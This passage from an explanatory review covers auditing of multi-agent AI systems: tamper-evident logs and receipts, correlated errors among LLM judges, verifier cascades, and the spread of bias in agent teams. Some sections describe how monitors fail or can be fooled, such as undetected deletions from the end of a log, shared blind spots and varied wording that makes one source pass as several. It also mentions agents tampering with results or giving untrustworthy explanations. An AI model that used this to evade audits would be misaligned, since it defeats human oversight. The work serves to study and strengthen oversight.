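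This makes each validator's job small, but the total work can be large. If ten validators each check two segments, they regenerate 20 in total, as many as the answer contains, and still miss the tampering 11% of the time because some of their choices overlap. If they divided the 20 segments among themselves, they would always catch it with the same amount of work. The random method has an advantage if some validators might be dishonest, since no validator has sole responsibility for an altered segment.

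The hardware requirement is a serious restriction. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one model of Nvidia processor and checked it on another, the check failed although nobody had tampered with anything. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which can change the next token. The method is therefore much better suited to a company that controls all its machines than to a network of agents with different owners.

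Even an exact match proves only how the text was produced. If the researcher's model misread the number of journeys, running it again under the same conditions would repeat the mistake. Chong and colleagues say that their method does not remove such errors.

### Receipts and tamper-evident logs

To run a model again, a validator needs a reliable record of what the model received the first time, and the agent under suspicion shouldn't keep that record. In Gupta (2025), *Verifiability-First Agents*, a separate program sits between the agent and its tools and produces a receipt for every call. The receipt contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the time, and a hash of both the input and the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if even one character of the data changes. The program signs each receipt with a secret key, so an agent without the key can't forge one.

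A log becomes tamper-evident if each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If somebody alters entry 50, its hash will no longer match the one in entry 51. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes. Nian and colleagues therefore rank logs on four levels: ordinary files that anyone can edit without detection, logs that only allow additions, logs with chained hashes, and logs with signatures that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log cannot show that nobody edited it before it was signed.

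A chain can also lose its most recent entries without anyone noticing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that, in a short test, its log revealed altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. One remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that records hashes of batches of entries on a blockchain, where outsiders can check them.

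Nian and colleagues measured the overhead that Aegis, the tool-call firewall Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) introduced in *AEGIS*, adds to each tool call. They report a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. The slowest 1% of calls took more than 23 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds cover signing, but also extracting each call's arguments, sending them to a server, scanning them for attacks and applying the operator's rules. Keeping the record takes far less time. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hashing, batching and signing. Both measurements come from the tools' developers.

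A complete log can show whether a person approved a tool call before the agent made it. It is harder to tell from the log whether an email revealed enough to identify a customer, because that depends on what the words mean. Nian and colleagues limit their claims to rules like the approval requirement, which can be checked without interpreting text.

Gupta's receipts are also limited because they contain hashes instead of the data. An auditor with a copy of the bus operator's annual report could confirm that the researcher had opened that file. Without a copy, the auditor could not recover the number of journeys from the receipt.

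Besides receipts, Gupta proposes that the operator write a specification of what the agent may do, and that small audit agents check the log against it. If they find something suspicious, the agent has to explain itself, and another program can pause it or take away its tools. Gupta also introduces OPERA, a benchmark for measuring how quickly such a system detects misbehaviour, but gives no results for it.

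Gupta tested the architecture itself in 150 episodes with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 for a simpler log monitor. That is a 45% reduction, although the paper's text lists it as 12.4%. The text also lists a false alarm rate under 7% and about six seconds to stop a violation, but the table has 9% and 9.2 seconds.

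Gupta does not report how many violations the system missed, and a system that detected only the obvious ones could have a very good average time. These results are weak evidence that the full design works. The step in which the agent explains itself still relies on the agent's word, because a signature proves only that the agent gave the explanation, not that it is true.

### Work with no external test

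For some tasks, such as summarising, no test or database can show whether the output as a whole is right. A program can check that every figure in a summary appears in the original, and a reader can trace each sentence to a passage, but a one-sided summary could pass both checks. Before reading the summary, an auditor could list the points a fair one should include, but that requires deciding what is important, which is the same problem the summariser had.

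An auditor can eventually check forecasts against outcomes. If an agent gives a 70% chance that passenger numbers will rise and they fall, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The auditor has to collect many forecasts and see whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Even with 100 independent forecasts, chance alone typically moves the result by four or five percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish a well-calibrated agent from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time. Before the outcomes are known, an auditor can check the data and arithmetic behind a forecast but not the forecast itself.

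The recommendation on the bus service is partly a judgement. A program can check that the subsidy is £5 a journey, which exceeds the council's £4 limit, but no database can establish whether £4 is the right limit or whether the council should make an exception for a village whose residents have no other way to reach a hospital. An auditor can check that the agent treats similar villages alike, but beyond that it can only compare the agent's opinion with somebody else's.

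## How much is agreement worth when the auditors share errors?

Auditors who have only opinions to rely on can collect more of them, but the jury theorem supports this only if the auditors' errors are independent. Errors are correlated when different agents err on the same items more often than they would by chance. A fairly simple formula shows how much this correlation reduces the value of a vote.

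### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ judges answer the same questions, and each scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correlation between two judges' scores, φ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Two judges who are each wrong on 32.5% of questions would both be wrong on about 11% of them if their errors were independent. With φ = 0.391, both are wrong on about 19%.

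Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's score, and assume for simplicity that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the panel's average score is then

$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr).$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

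$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\varphi$ and never exceeds it. If φ is 0.1, a thousand judges are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. None of this correlation came from judges conforming to one another, because they never saw each other's answers.

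Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task where the judge picks the more likely of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where it picks the better of two chatbot answers. To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated panels with the same error rates, but with errors correlated only because some items were harder than others.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent panel | Shortfall (points) |
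|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| Choosing a chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The 94% is this high partly because there are three possible labels. Independent judges' errors would often split between the two wrong labels, while the real judges tended to choose the same wrong one. With only two labels, nine independent judges who are each right about two-thirds of the time would get about 87% by voting.

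All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would almost never all choose the same wrong label. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel was right only 63.1% of the time, but they were wrong too often for an operator to treat them as nearly certain.

Adding judges helped very little. An average panel of five was already worth 1.96 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

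Kohli also tried three alternatives to a plain vote. One estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another weights judges by their measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any task. The third, which uses the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on the explanation task.

Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme could do much better. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on the second set of sentence pairs it would have closed nearly half of the shortfall. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, but so does weighting by accuracy. The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces the noise, but it doesn't limit what one can learn from the votes.

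The sentence pairs also make the judges look worse than they might on other data. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so a "wrong" judge may have sided with a large minority of the annotators. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

None of these tasks is agent work. Judging whether one sentence implies another is quite different from checking a tool call or another agent's code, so the correlation between auditors' errors could be higher or lower in agent work. A developer can measure that correlation by running the auditors on messages whose correctness is already known. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

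### When an answer must pass every check

Many systems run their auditors' checks in series instead of taking a vote, and return an answer only if it passes every check. If each check passes 30% of wrong answers and the checks are independent, only 0.24% of wrong answers get through five of them. A few checks would then be enough to make an unreliable agent very reliable.

But the wrong answers that pass the first check tend to be the ones that are harder to catch. Suppose 75 out of 100 wrong answers are obvious, each with a 10% chance of passing any given check, and the other 25 are subtle, each with a 90% chance. On average, 30 pass the first check, and 22.5 of those are subtle. The second check therefore passes 70% of the remaining wrong answers, leaving 21, whereas independent checks would have left nine. After a third check, about 18 remain instead of three.

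Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general model. Each wrong answer has its own probability, α, of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that survive $k$ checks, $m_k$, is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all wrong answers. If a share $p$ of the answers was right to begin with, and no check ever rejects a right answer, the share of right answers among those that pass is

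$$r_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m_k}.$$

In Han's main example, half the answers are wrong, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and α varies enough that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows what percentage of the answers that pass every check are right. The last column assumes that each check also rejects a third of the right answers on average.

| Checks | Independent | Correlated | Correlated, with false rejects |
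|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 99.999 | 98.2 | 75.1 |
| 20 | over 99.999 | 99.4 | 62.3 |

Assuming that checks are independent makes no difference when there is only one, so the problem is easy to miss. With five checks, the true error rate is 4.7%, about 20 times what an operator who assumed independence would expect. With ten, it is about 3,000 times the expected rate.

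Measuring the correlation takes only two verdicts on each wrong answer in a set. An auditor with a 30% false accept rate would pass 9% of the wrong answers both times if the verdicts were independent. If it passes 15.3% both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The wrong answers must come from the team that the auditor will check, since an auditor could be worse at spotting that team's errors than other teams'.

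### Blind spots

Reliability in the middle column keeps rising slowly because every wrong answer would eventually fail a check. A blind spot is a class of errors that an auditor passes every time. If 5% of wrong answers fall into one, at least that share will survive any number of checks. Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, the 50 right ones and 2.5 wrong ones always get through, so reliability cannot exceed 50 / 52.5 = 95.2%.

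This ceiling depends on the agents doing the work as well as on the auditor. If only ten of the 100 answers were wrong, the same blind spot would let through an average of 0.5 wrong answers, and the ceiling would be 99.4%.

A blind spot is much harder to measure than a correlation. Han simulated one auditor that always passed a tenth of the wrong answers and another that passed those same answers 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91%, while the second could in theory approach 100%. With five verdicts on each answer, the two auditors produced almost the same data, and the difference became clear only with 50.

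### When another check does harm

The last column of the table peaks at five checks and then falls. A check improves the mix only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. At the first check, right answers have a 67% chance of passing and wrong ones have a 30% chance. By the sixth, most of the obvious errors are gone, and the remaining wrong answers have a 77.7% chance of passing, compared with 76.5% for the remaining right answers. The sixth check therefore removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

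Even the peak is less attractive than it looks, because by then the five checks have rejected about 82% of the right answers. A system that can keep generating new answers spends more time and money as a result, but one with only one attempt at each task would usually return nothing.

With other numbers, extra checks could help indefinitely or stop mattering. The long-run effect depends on whether more wrong answers or more right answers nearly always pass. An auditor's average accuracy does not determine this, since the auditor in the last column is more than twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

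Han tested this only on synthetic verdicts generated from the statistical model itself. The estimation method could recover the correlation and predict the effect of further checks, but the tests don't show that real auditors behave this way. The statistical model also treats all checks as alike, which is reasonable when one AI model is asked five times but not when an AI model is followed by a test suite.

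### Why auditors miss the same errors

The most direct evidence of a real blind spot comes from models that check their own output. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these came from outside, so they evidently had the knowledge to find them. This is mildly encouraging for multi-agent systems, because an agent may examine a peer's message more critically than its own draft, even if both agents run on the same model.

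Different models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

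On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven percentage points more often, other things being equal, and so did two with the same base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, which suggests that better models may not make panels more independent.

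Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 questions, and found seven questions where at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Accurate models would agree on such questions. But these are a few extreme cases, and faulty answer keys probably don't explain most of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

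Shared errors distort audits in a predictable direction. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong.

Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies was worth only 1.93 votes. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one sold by Google and the other by Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions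 both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

Judges can also favour answers from their own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose between answers written by models from these families. Each family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other judges, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

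The study compared how different judges treated the same answers. If it had only compared how each judge treated its own family and others, the Yi judge would have looked impartial, because it gave Yi's answers about average support. But the other judges rated those answers worse than average.

Judges' preference for answers from related models may come partly from familiarity. On average, a judge gave each token in a related model's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this difference shrank the statistical effect of model family by 61%. Something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing, so this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

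The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family preference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges reversed their choice 55% of the time, mostly because they favoured whichever answer came first. Kohli's nine judges also tended to favour the first answer on RewardBench. If every judge in a panel sees the answers in the same order, this preference biases them all toward the same answer, so a panel should at least vary the order.

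### Copies that look like confirmation

Auditors can also make the same error because they share a faulty source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a program cannot reliably detect this from the auditors' reports alone.

Suppose two agents report that passenger numbers rose, each is right 70% of the time, and a rise and a fall were equally likely beforehand. If the agents worked independently, the probability of a rise is

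$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=84.5\%.$$

If two agents each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time and make errors independently, an answer they agree on has about an 84% chance of being right. If one agent copied the other, the chance is still 70%. The two reports may be word for word the same in both cases, so a program that sees nothing else has to give the same probability for both. Whatever probability it gives will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

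Bara then measured the effect with a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. The model read invented memos about companies and estimated their quarterly revenue, which took some arithmetic. A program combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo.

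The extra reports made the program much more confident but hardly more accurate. Using 32 reports instead of one lowered the typical error only from about 96 to 87, on revenues that averaged about 500. Rereading a memo can't correct errors in the memo itself, and the model also tended to repeat its own arithmetic mistakes. Its errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72.

When each of 16 reports drew on its own memo, the range contained the truth 93% of the time, compared with 40% when all 16 drew on the same memo. The number of reports was the same, so the difference came from the number of sources.

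Similar wording can be an unreliable sign that reports are copies. Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports and counted each group as one source. Varying the wording of the explanations raised the program's count by 1.4 sources on average, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara chose the wording to mislead the program, so ordinary reports might be easier to sort, but an agent could use the same method to pass off one source as several.

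A group therefore needs a record of which sources each agent used, such as the log of its tool calls. A better program that used this information gave accurate ranges between 85% and 94% of the time. This rose to 94–95% when the program also allowed for the model's repeated mistakes, though Bara tried that correction only after seeing the simpler version fall short. Even a complete log can omit a connection, because two documents with different names may rest on the same unrecorded source.

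### Another model, another source or a tool

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second auditor helps when it uses a different model, a different source of data, or both. In the simulations, an agent proposes an action, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and two auditors must approve it. The agent and the first auditor rely on the same data, which may be out of date. The table shows the percentage of unsafe proposals that both auditors approved.

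| Second auditor | All faults | Shared data out of date | All data out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 74.2 | 91.5 | 87.4 |
| Different model, same data | 62.9 | 81.7 | 75.3 |
| Same model, separate data | 33.3 | 9.8 | 80.5 |
| Different model, separate data | 22.9 | 7.3 | 41.4 |

Across all faults, changing the model lowered the false accept rate by 11.3 percentage points, and changing the source lowered it by 40.9. This gap depends on which faults the researchers simulated, many of which involved outdated data. When the separate source was also outdated, changing the model helped more than changing the source.

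Using both a different model and separate data gave the lowest false accept rate, but the different model, Phi-4-mini, also rejected 63% of safe proposals. With this pair of auditors, the system reached its goal safely in 27.5% of scenarios, compared with 45.3% when the same model made both checks and only the data differed. Part of the apparent gain from using a different model came from its tendency to reject most proposals, safe or unsafe.

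A separate source also helps only if the auditor can interpret it. In a test on financial tables, Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. All the auditors in this study were small models with about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might use the evidence better.

A tool worked better than both remedies when it could check the whole condition. Zheng, Li and colleagues ran 216 trials on a real database. In one arrangement, the database checked every condition in the same step as it made the change, and this allowed no unsafe actions and completed 81% of the tasks safely. Two different models, one with separate data, allowed 12 unsafe actions and completed 41% safely.

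All 12 happened when another program changed the database after the models had approved the action but before the agent carried it out. The models' evidence had been correct when they read it, so better or additional models would not have helped. But the database's check allowed unsafe actions in 13% of the trials, more than the two models did, when the researchers left out some of its conditions, including whether a person had approved the change.

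## Can audits stop biased information from spreading?

Audits can slow the spread of bias, but no filter that researchers have tested stops it reliably. This is partly because bias is hard to measure. It may appear only across many decisions, so an auditor cannot always find it by rechecking one output, as it could with a division error.

### Matched applicants

Suppose a bus operator uses an agent to screen applications from drivers. An auditor takes 200 applications and submits each one twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B. Nothing else differs. The auditor then repeats the test on a team of three agents who discuss each application. These are invented results:

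| Result for the pair | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlists both versions | 82 | 70 |
| Shortlists only the A version | 18 | 30 |
| Shortlists only the B version | 10 | 10 |
| Shortlists neither | 90 | 90 |

The single agent shortlists 50% of the A versions and 46% of the B versions, a gap of four percentage points. The team shortlists 50% and 40%, a gap of ten points. The amplification ratio is the team's gap divided by the single agent's gap, or 2.5.

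An auditor who reads one message at a time would probably miss this bias. If the team rejects a B version for "only two years' experience of driving buses", the auditor needs the A version to see that the team considered the same experience enough there.

One pair isn't enough either, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and ten of the team's 40 split pairs went the other way. If names made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tests.

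The single agent's split of 18 to 10 is much weaker evidence. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five, so the agent may not be biased. That makes the ratio of 2.5 unreliable. If the agent's true gap were two points, the ratio would be five, and if the gap were zero, the ratio would be undefined. Reporting both gaps along with the ratio is therefore better, especially for agents that seem almost unbiased on their own.

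If the operator can't submit duplicates, the auditor can compare the shortlisting rates of real applicants from each group. This is weaker evidence, because the groups may also differ in experience.

### Stereotypes in a discussion

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* tracks stereotypes as four agents discuss multiple-choice questions about people, such as who got drunk at an office outing. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is always "unknown", and each of the other two options relies on a stereotype. The agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own for up to four rounds.

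The researchers calculate three rates for each round. The emergence rate is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time. The propagation rate is the share of agents not already giving that answer that switch to it after it has appeared. The amplification rate is the number of agents giving stereotyped answers divided by the number that did so at the start. If one of four agents gives such an answer at the start and three do at the end, the rate is 3.

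In the worst settings, emergence exceeded 70%, propagation exceeded 80%, and amplification exceeded 3. Emergence and propagation were highest in the first round, so an audit at the end of the discussion probably comes too late to prevent much of the spread.

The next table shows the percentage of conversations on BBQ, one of three question sets, that ended without a stereotyped answer. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

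| | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent other groups | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Team, cooperating | 84.3 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Team, debating | 77.6 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| Team, competing | 26.7 | 71.8 | 86.5 |

The researchers count a conversation as passing only if every agent's final answer is free of stereotypes, so a team has to give four such answers and a single agent only one. If four agents were each right 86.4% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 56% of conversations. The cooperating team's 84.3% is far higher, but agents running on the same model would make many of the same errors even without talking to each other. The table therefore doesn't show whether cooperation spread bias or reduced it.

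The drop to 26.7% is too large to explain this way. Much of it comes from the instructions, which tell each competing agent to advocate its group's answer even though the right answer favours no group.

Conversations ended without stereotypes more often when agents read fewer of their peers' messages. In teams of five GPT-4o-mini agents, 82% did so when every agent read all the others' messages, compared with 87% when the agents were arranged in a chain. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 71% and 84%.

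### A line of judges

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) use a test closer to the driver example. Each of their 70 scenarios describes three people of different ages, genders and races in the same situation, such as applying for a visa or waiting for a kidney. An agent divides a probability of 1 among the three to show who should get priority, and explains why. Three more agents then do the same in turn, each after reading the earlier reasoning.

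Li and colleagues treat an equal split as unbiased and measure departures from it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For three options, the version in their worked example simplifies to

$$G=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(p_{\max}-p_{\min}),$$

where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest probabilities. A split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.267, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.4. Dividing a later agent's average by the first agent's gives the "relative Gini", which for these two splits would be 1.5. (Elsewhere the paper gives a formula that makes every value half as large again, but the ratios are the same.)

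With four identical agents, the average Gini coefficient rose by 22% to 65% for seven of the eight models. It fell by 20% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Li and colleagues describe amplification as consistent. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.077 to 0.109, so the gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points.

Ranking models by relative increase can also be misleading. GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio, 1.65, but ended at 0.163. DeepSeek-R1 had a ratio of 1.42 and ended higher, at 0.384.

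The paper claims that teams amplify bias even when the agents are neutral on their own. But the first agents leaned slightly, although some of this may be rounding. A split of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a Gini coefficient of 0.067, and a Gemini agent once chose it as the most even split available. GPT-4o's starting average was only slightly higher.

The prompts probably exaggerated the bias, because they told every agent to consider factors such as age, race and gender. Some of the people also differed in other ways. In one scenario, only one of three candidates for a software job had launched a diversity initiative, and the GPT-4o agents gave this as a reason for choosing that candidate. An auditor who makes matched applications has to check for such differences, or they will mistake a sensible preference for bias.

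In another example, a harmless-looking sentence started the process. Three salespeople aged 40, 60 and 90 applied for a US visa with the same job offer and qualifications. A Gemini agent gave them shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After the researchers added "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society" to the prompt, the first agent gave the 40-year-old 0.6 and the 90-year-old 0.1, and the next three agents raised the 40-year-old's share to 0.7.

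A fact-checker might well approve that sentence. The mistake was using it to decide who should get a visa. Most of the damage occurred in the first agent's reply, before any discussion.

### An agent with hidden instructions

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents used school records to predict whether students would pass or fail. The researchers secretly told some agents to favour either female or male students in borderline cases. They used five recent models and measured how far the predictions moved from those the same system made without the instruction.

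Let $b$ be a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and $r$ its rate with it. The researchers' measure, favor bias strength, is

$$(b_{\text{favoured}}-r_{\text{favoured}})+(r_{\text{other}}-b_{\text{other}}).$$

If the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 20% and the other group's rises from 30% to 35%, the result is 15 percentage points.

In the simpler system, an explanation agent summarises patterns in the data and a prediction agent uses the summary. The larger system adds a judge and a statistical program trained on past students' records. If the prediction agent and the program agree on pass or fail, the system uses the program's estimate. Otherwise, the judge decides. The program doesn't read prompts, so the hidden instruction cannot affect it.

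The table shows the shift towards female students on the mathematics records, in percentage points.

| Model | Simpler system, biased prediction agent | Larger system, biased prediction agent | Larger system, all agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 47.6 | 7.7 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.3 | 4.4 | 14.3 |

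The program and the judge together cut the average shift by 74%, from 20.5 points to 5.4. When every agent, including the judge, had the instruction, the average rose to 15.7.

According to the abstract, biasing every agent at once can have a greater effect than the sum of biasing each one separately. This was clearly true only for Gemini 3, where the combined effect was 36.6 points and the sum of the separate effects was 18.8. The combined effect was also larger for GPT-5.4, but the difference was within the margin of error. For the other three models, it was smaller than the sum. The mathematics test set was also small, with 79 of the 395 students.

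A score of zero means only that the instruction changed nothing, not that the system is fair. If the original system already favoured one group, or the program had learned an unfair pattern from the school records, the measure would not reveal it.

### A stubborn minority

In the opinion experiment by Berjawi and colleagues, 50 Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policies for ten rounds, and each agent read all the others' messages. Up to ten agents stayed fixed at "strongly agree" (+2). The others started near 0 on average, so they could shift by at most about two points. The table shows how far they moved.

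| Fixed agents | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

With ten fixed agents, the other agents moved almost all the way on three of the topics, but they still moved 35–41% as far on those topics without any fixed agents. On climate action, the shift was smaller with two fixed agents than with none. An auditor who compared only the first and last rounds would attribute too much of the movement to the fixed agents, so the auditor needs a run without them for comparison.

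Berjawi and colleagues attribute the unprompted drift to the model's own bias. That bias may be a tendency to agree rather than a political leaning, since the agents moved towards both stricter immigration policy and more climate action. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the fixed agents held the position "agree" on every topic. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with the fixed agents set to "strongly disagree".

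They also compared the agents with a standard formula for opinion change, which gave a shift of only 0.47 with ten fixed agents. They conclude that exchanging arguments makes a group easier to sway. However, the formula pulls everyone back towards their starting opinion each round, while the prompts reminded agents only of their previous opinion. The researchers chose the strength of the formula's pull, and a different strength could have made the gap between the formula and the agents larger or smaller.

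The other agents' wording also grew more similar to the minority's, even where their opinions had moved only moderately. An auditor who judged agreement from the text could therefore overestimate how much the agents agreed. Asking each agent separately for its position would be safer.

### Why the results differ

The amplification figures aren't comparable. A figure of 3 in the stereotype experiments means three times as many agents gave biased answers, while a relative Gini of 1.5 means the same number of judges expressed a stronger preference.

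A ratio such as the amplification rate also depends on its starting value. A team of four with one biased agent can reach a rate of 4, but one that starts with three biased agents can only reach 1.33. This probably helps explain an odd result in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*. Cooperating and debating GPT teams had amplification rates above 2 but still ended with fewer stereotypes than competing teams, whose rate fell slightly over time.

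The tasks constrained the agents' answers to different degrees. A student's earlier grades are strong evidence about the final exam, and the hidden instruction applied only to borderline cases. Nothing comparable limits how far an agent's position on immigration policy can shift.

For an auditor, the most useful difference between these systems is whether any part works independently of the conversation. In the visa example, each agent read the previous agents' reasons for favouring youth and treated them as support. The agents in the stereotype study often shared stereotypes from the start, much as panels of judges share factual errors. In the exam system, the statistical program never received the biased reasoning, and bias fell sharply as long as the judge was also unbiased.

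### Filters that act on the agents

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* tested five defences against an attack that told an agent to favour one social group "at all costs". Two were warnings about "jailbreak attempts", which try to make a model break its rules, but they didn't mention stereotypes. Another two gave agents a false memory of rejecting the claim that engineers from Asia are the best, and in one of these the remembered reply also warned other agents about the claim. The fifth added more agents with no group identity.

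Most of the defences helped somewhat, and adding neutral agents helped most. But with Llama 3.1 8B, no more than about 6% of conversations ended without bias under any defence. Adding neutral agents also makes the attacked agent a smaller part of the team, so they may have diluted the bias without correcting any other agent. The researchers didn't test these defences on stereotypes that arise without an attack.

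A dedicated reviewer reduced bias only slightly and temporarily in experiments by Li and colleagues, who put a judge, an analyst, a reviewer and a summariser in a chain. Averaged over the eight models, the gap between the most and least favoured person was 18 percentage points after the judge, 23 after the analyst, 21 after the reviewer and 26 after the summariser. The reviewer's instructions were to evaluate the soundness of the earlier analyses and did not mention bias. The reviewer also could not block those analyses. Putting the reviewer last, or letting it withhold a message, might work better, but Li and colleagues did not try either.

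The judge in the exam system did have the power to decide. When both of the other agents were biased and the judge was not, the average shift towards female students was 8.7 points, compared with 22.5 in the system with no judge or program. The researchers introduced the judge and the program at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge.

The bus operator could hide applicants' names, ages and pronouns so that the screening agents can't react to them, but none of the four studies tested this. Other details can reveal the same information, as 40 years' experience reveals a minimum age. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group to count the outcomes, so the operator would have to keep that information where the screening agents can't read it.

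Removing the agents' own group identities in the stereotype study raised the competing team's score from 26.7% to 86.5%. This suggests that developers shouldn't make an agent represent a social group without a good reason. The evidence for hiding how many agents support each answer comes from Ji and colleagues' medical questions, where a judge reading anonymous evidence chose popular wrong answers less often. Those were factual errors, so the result may not apply to stereotypes.

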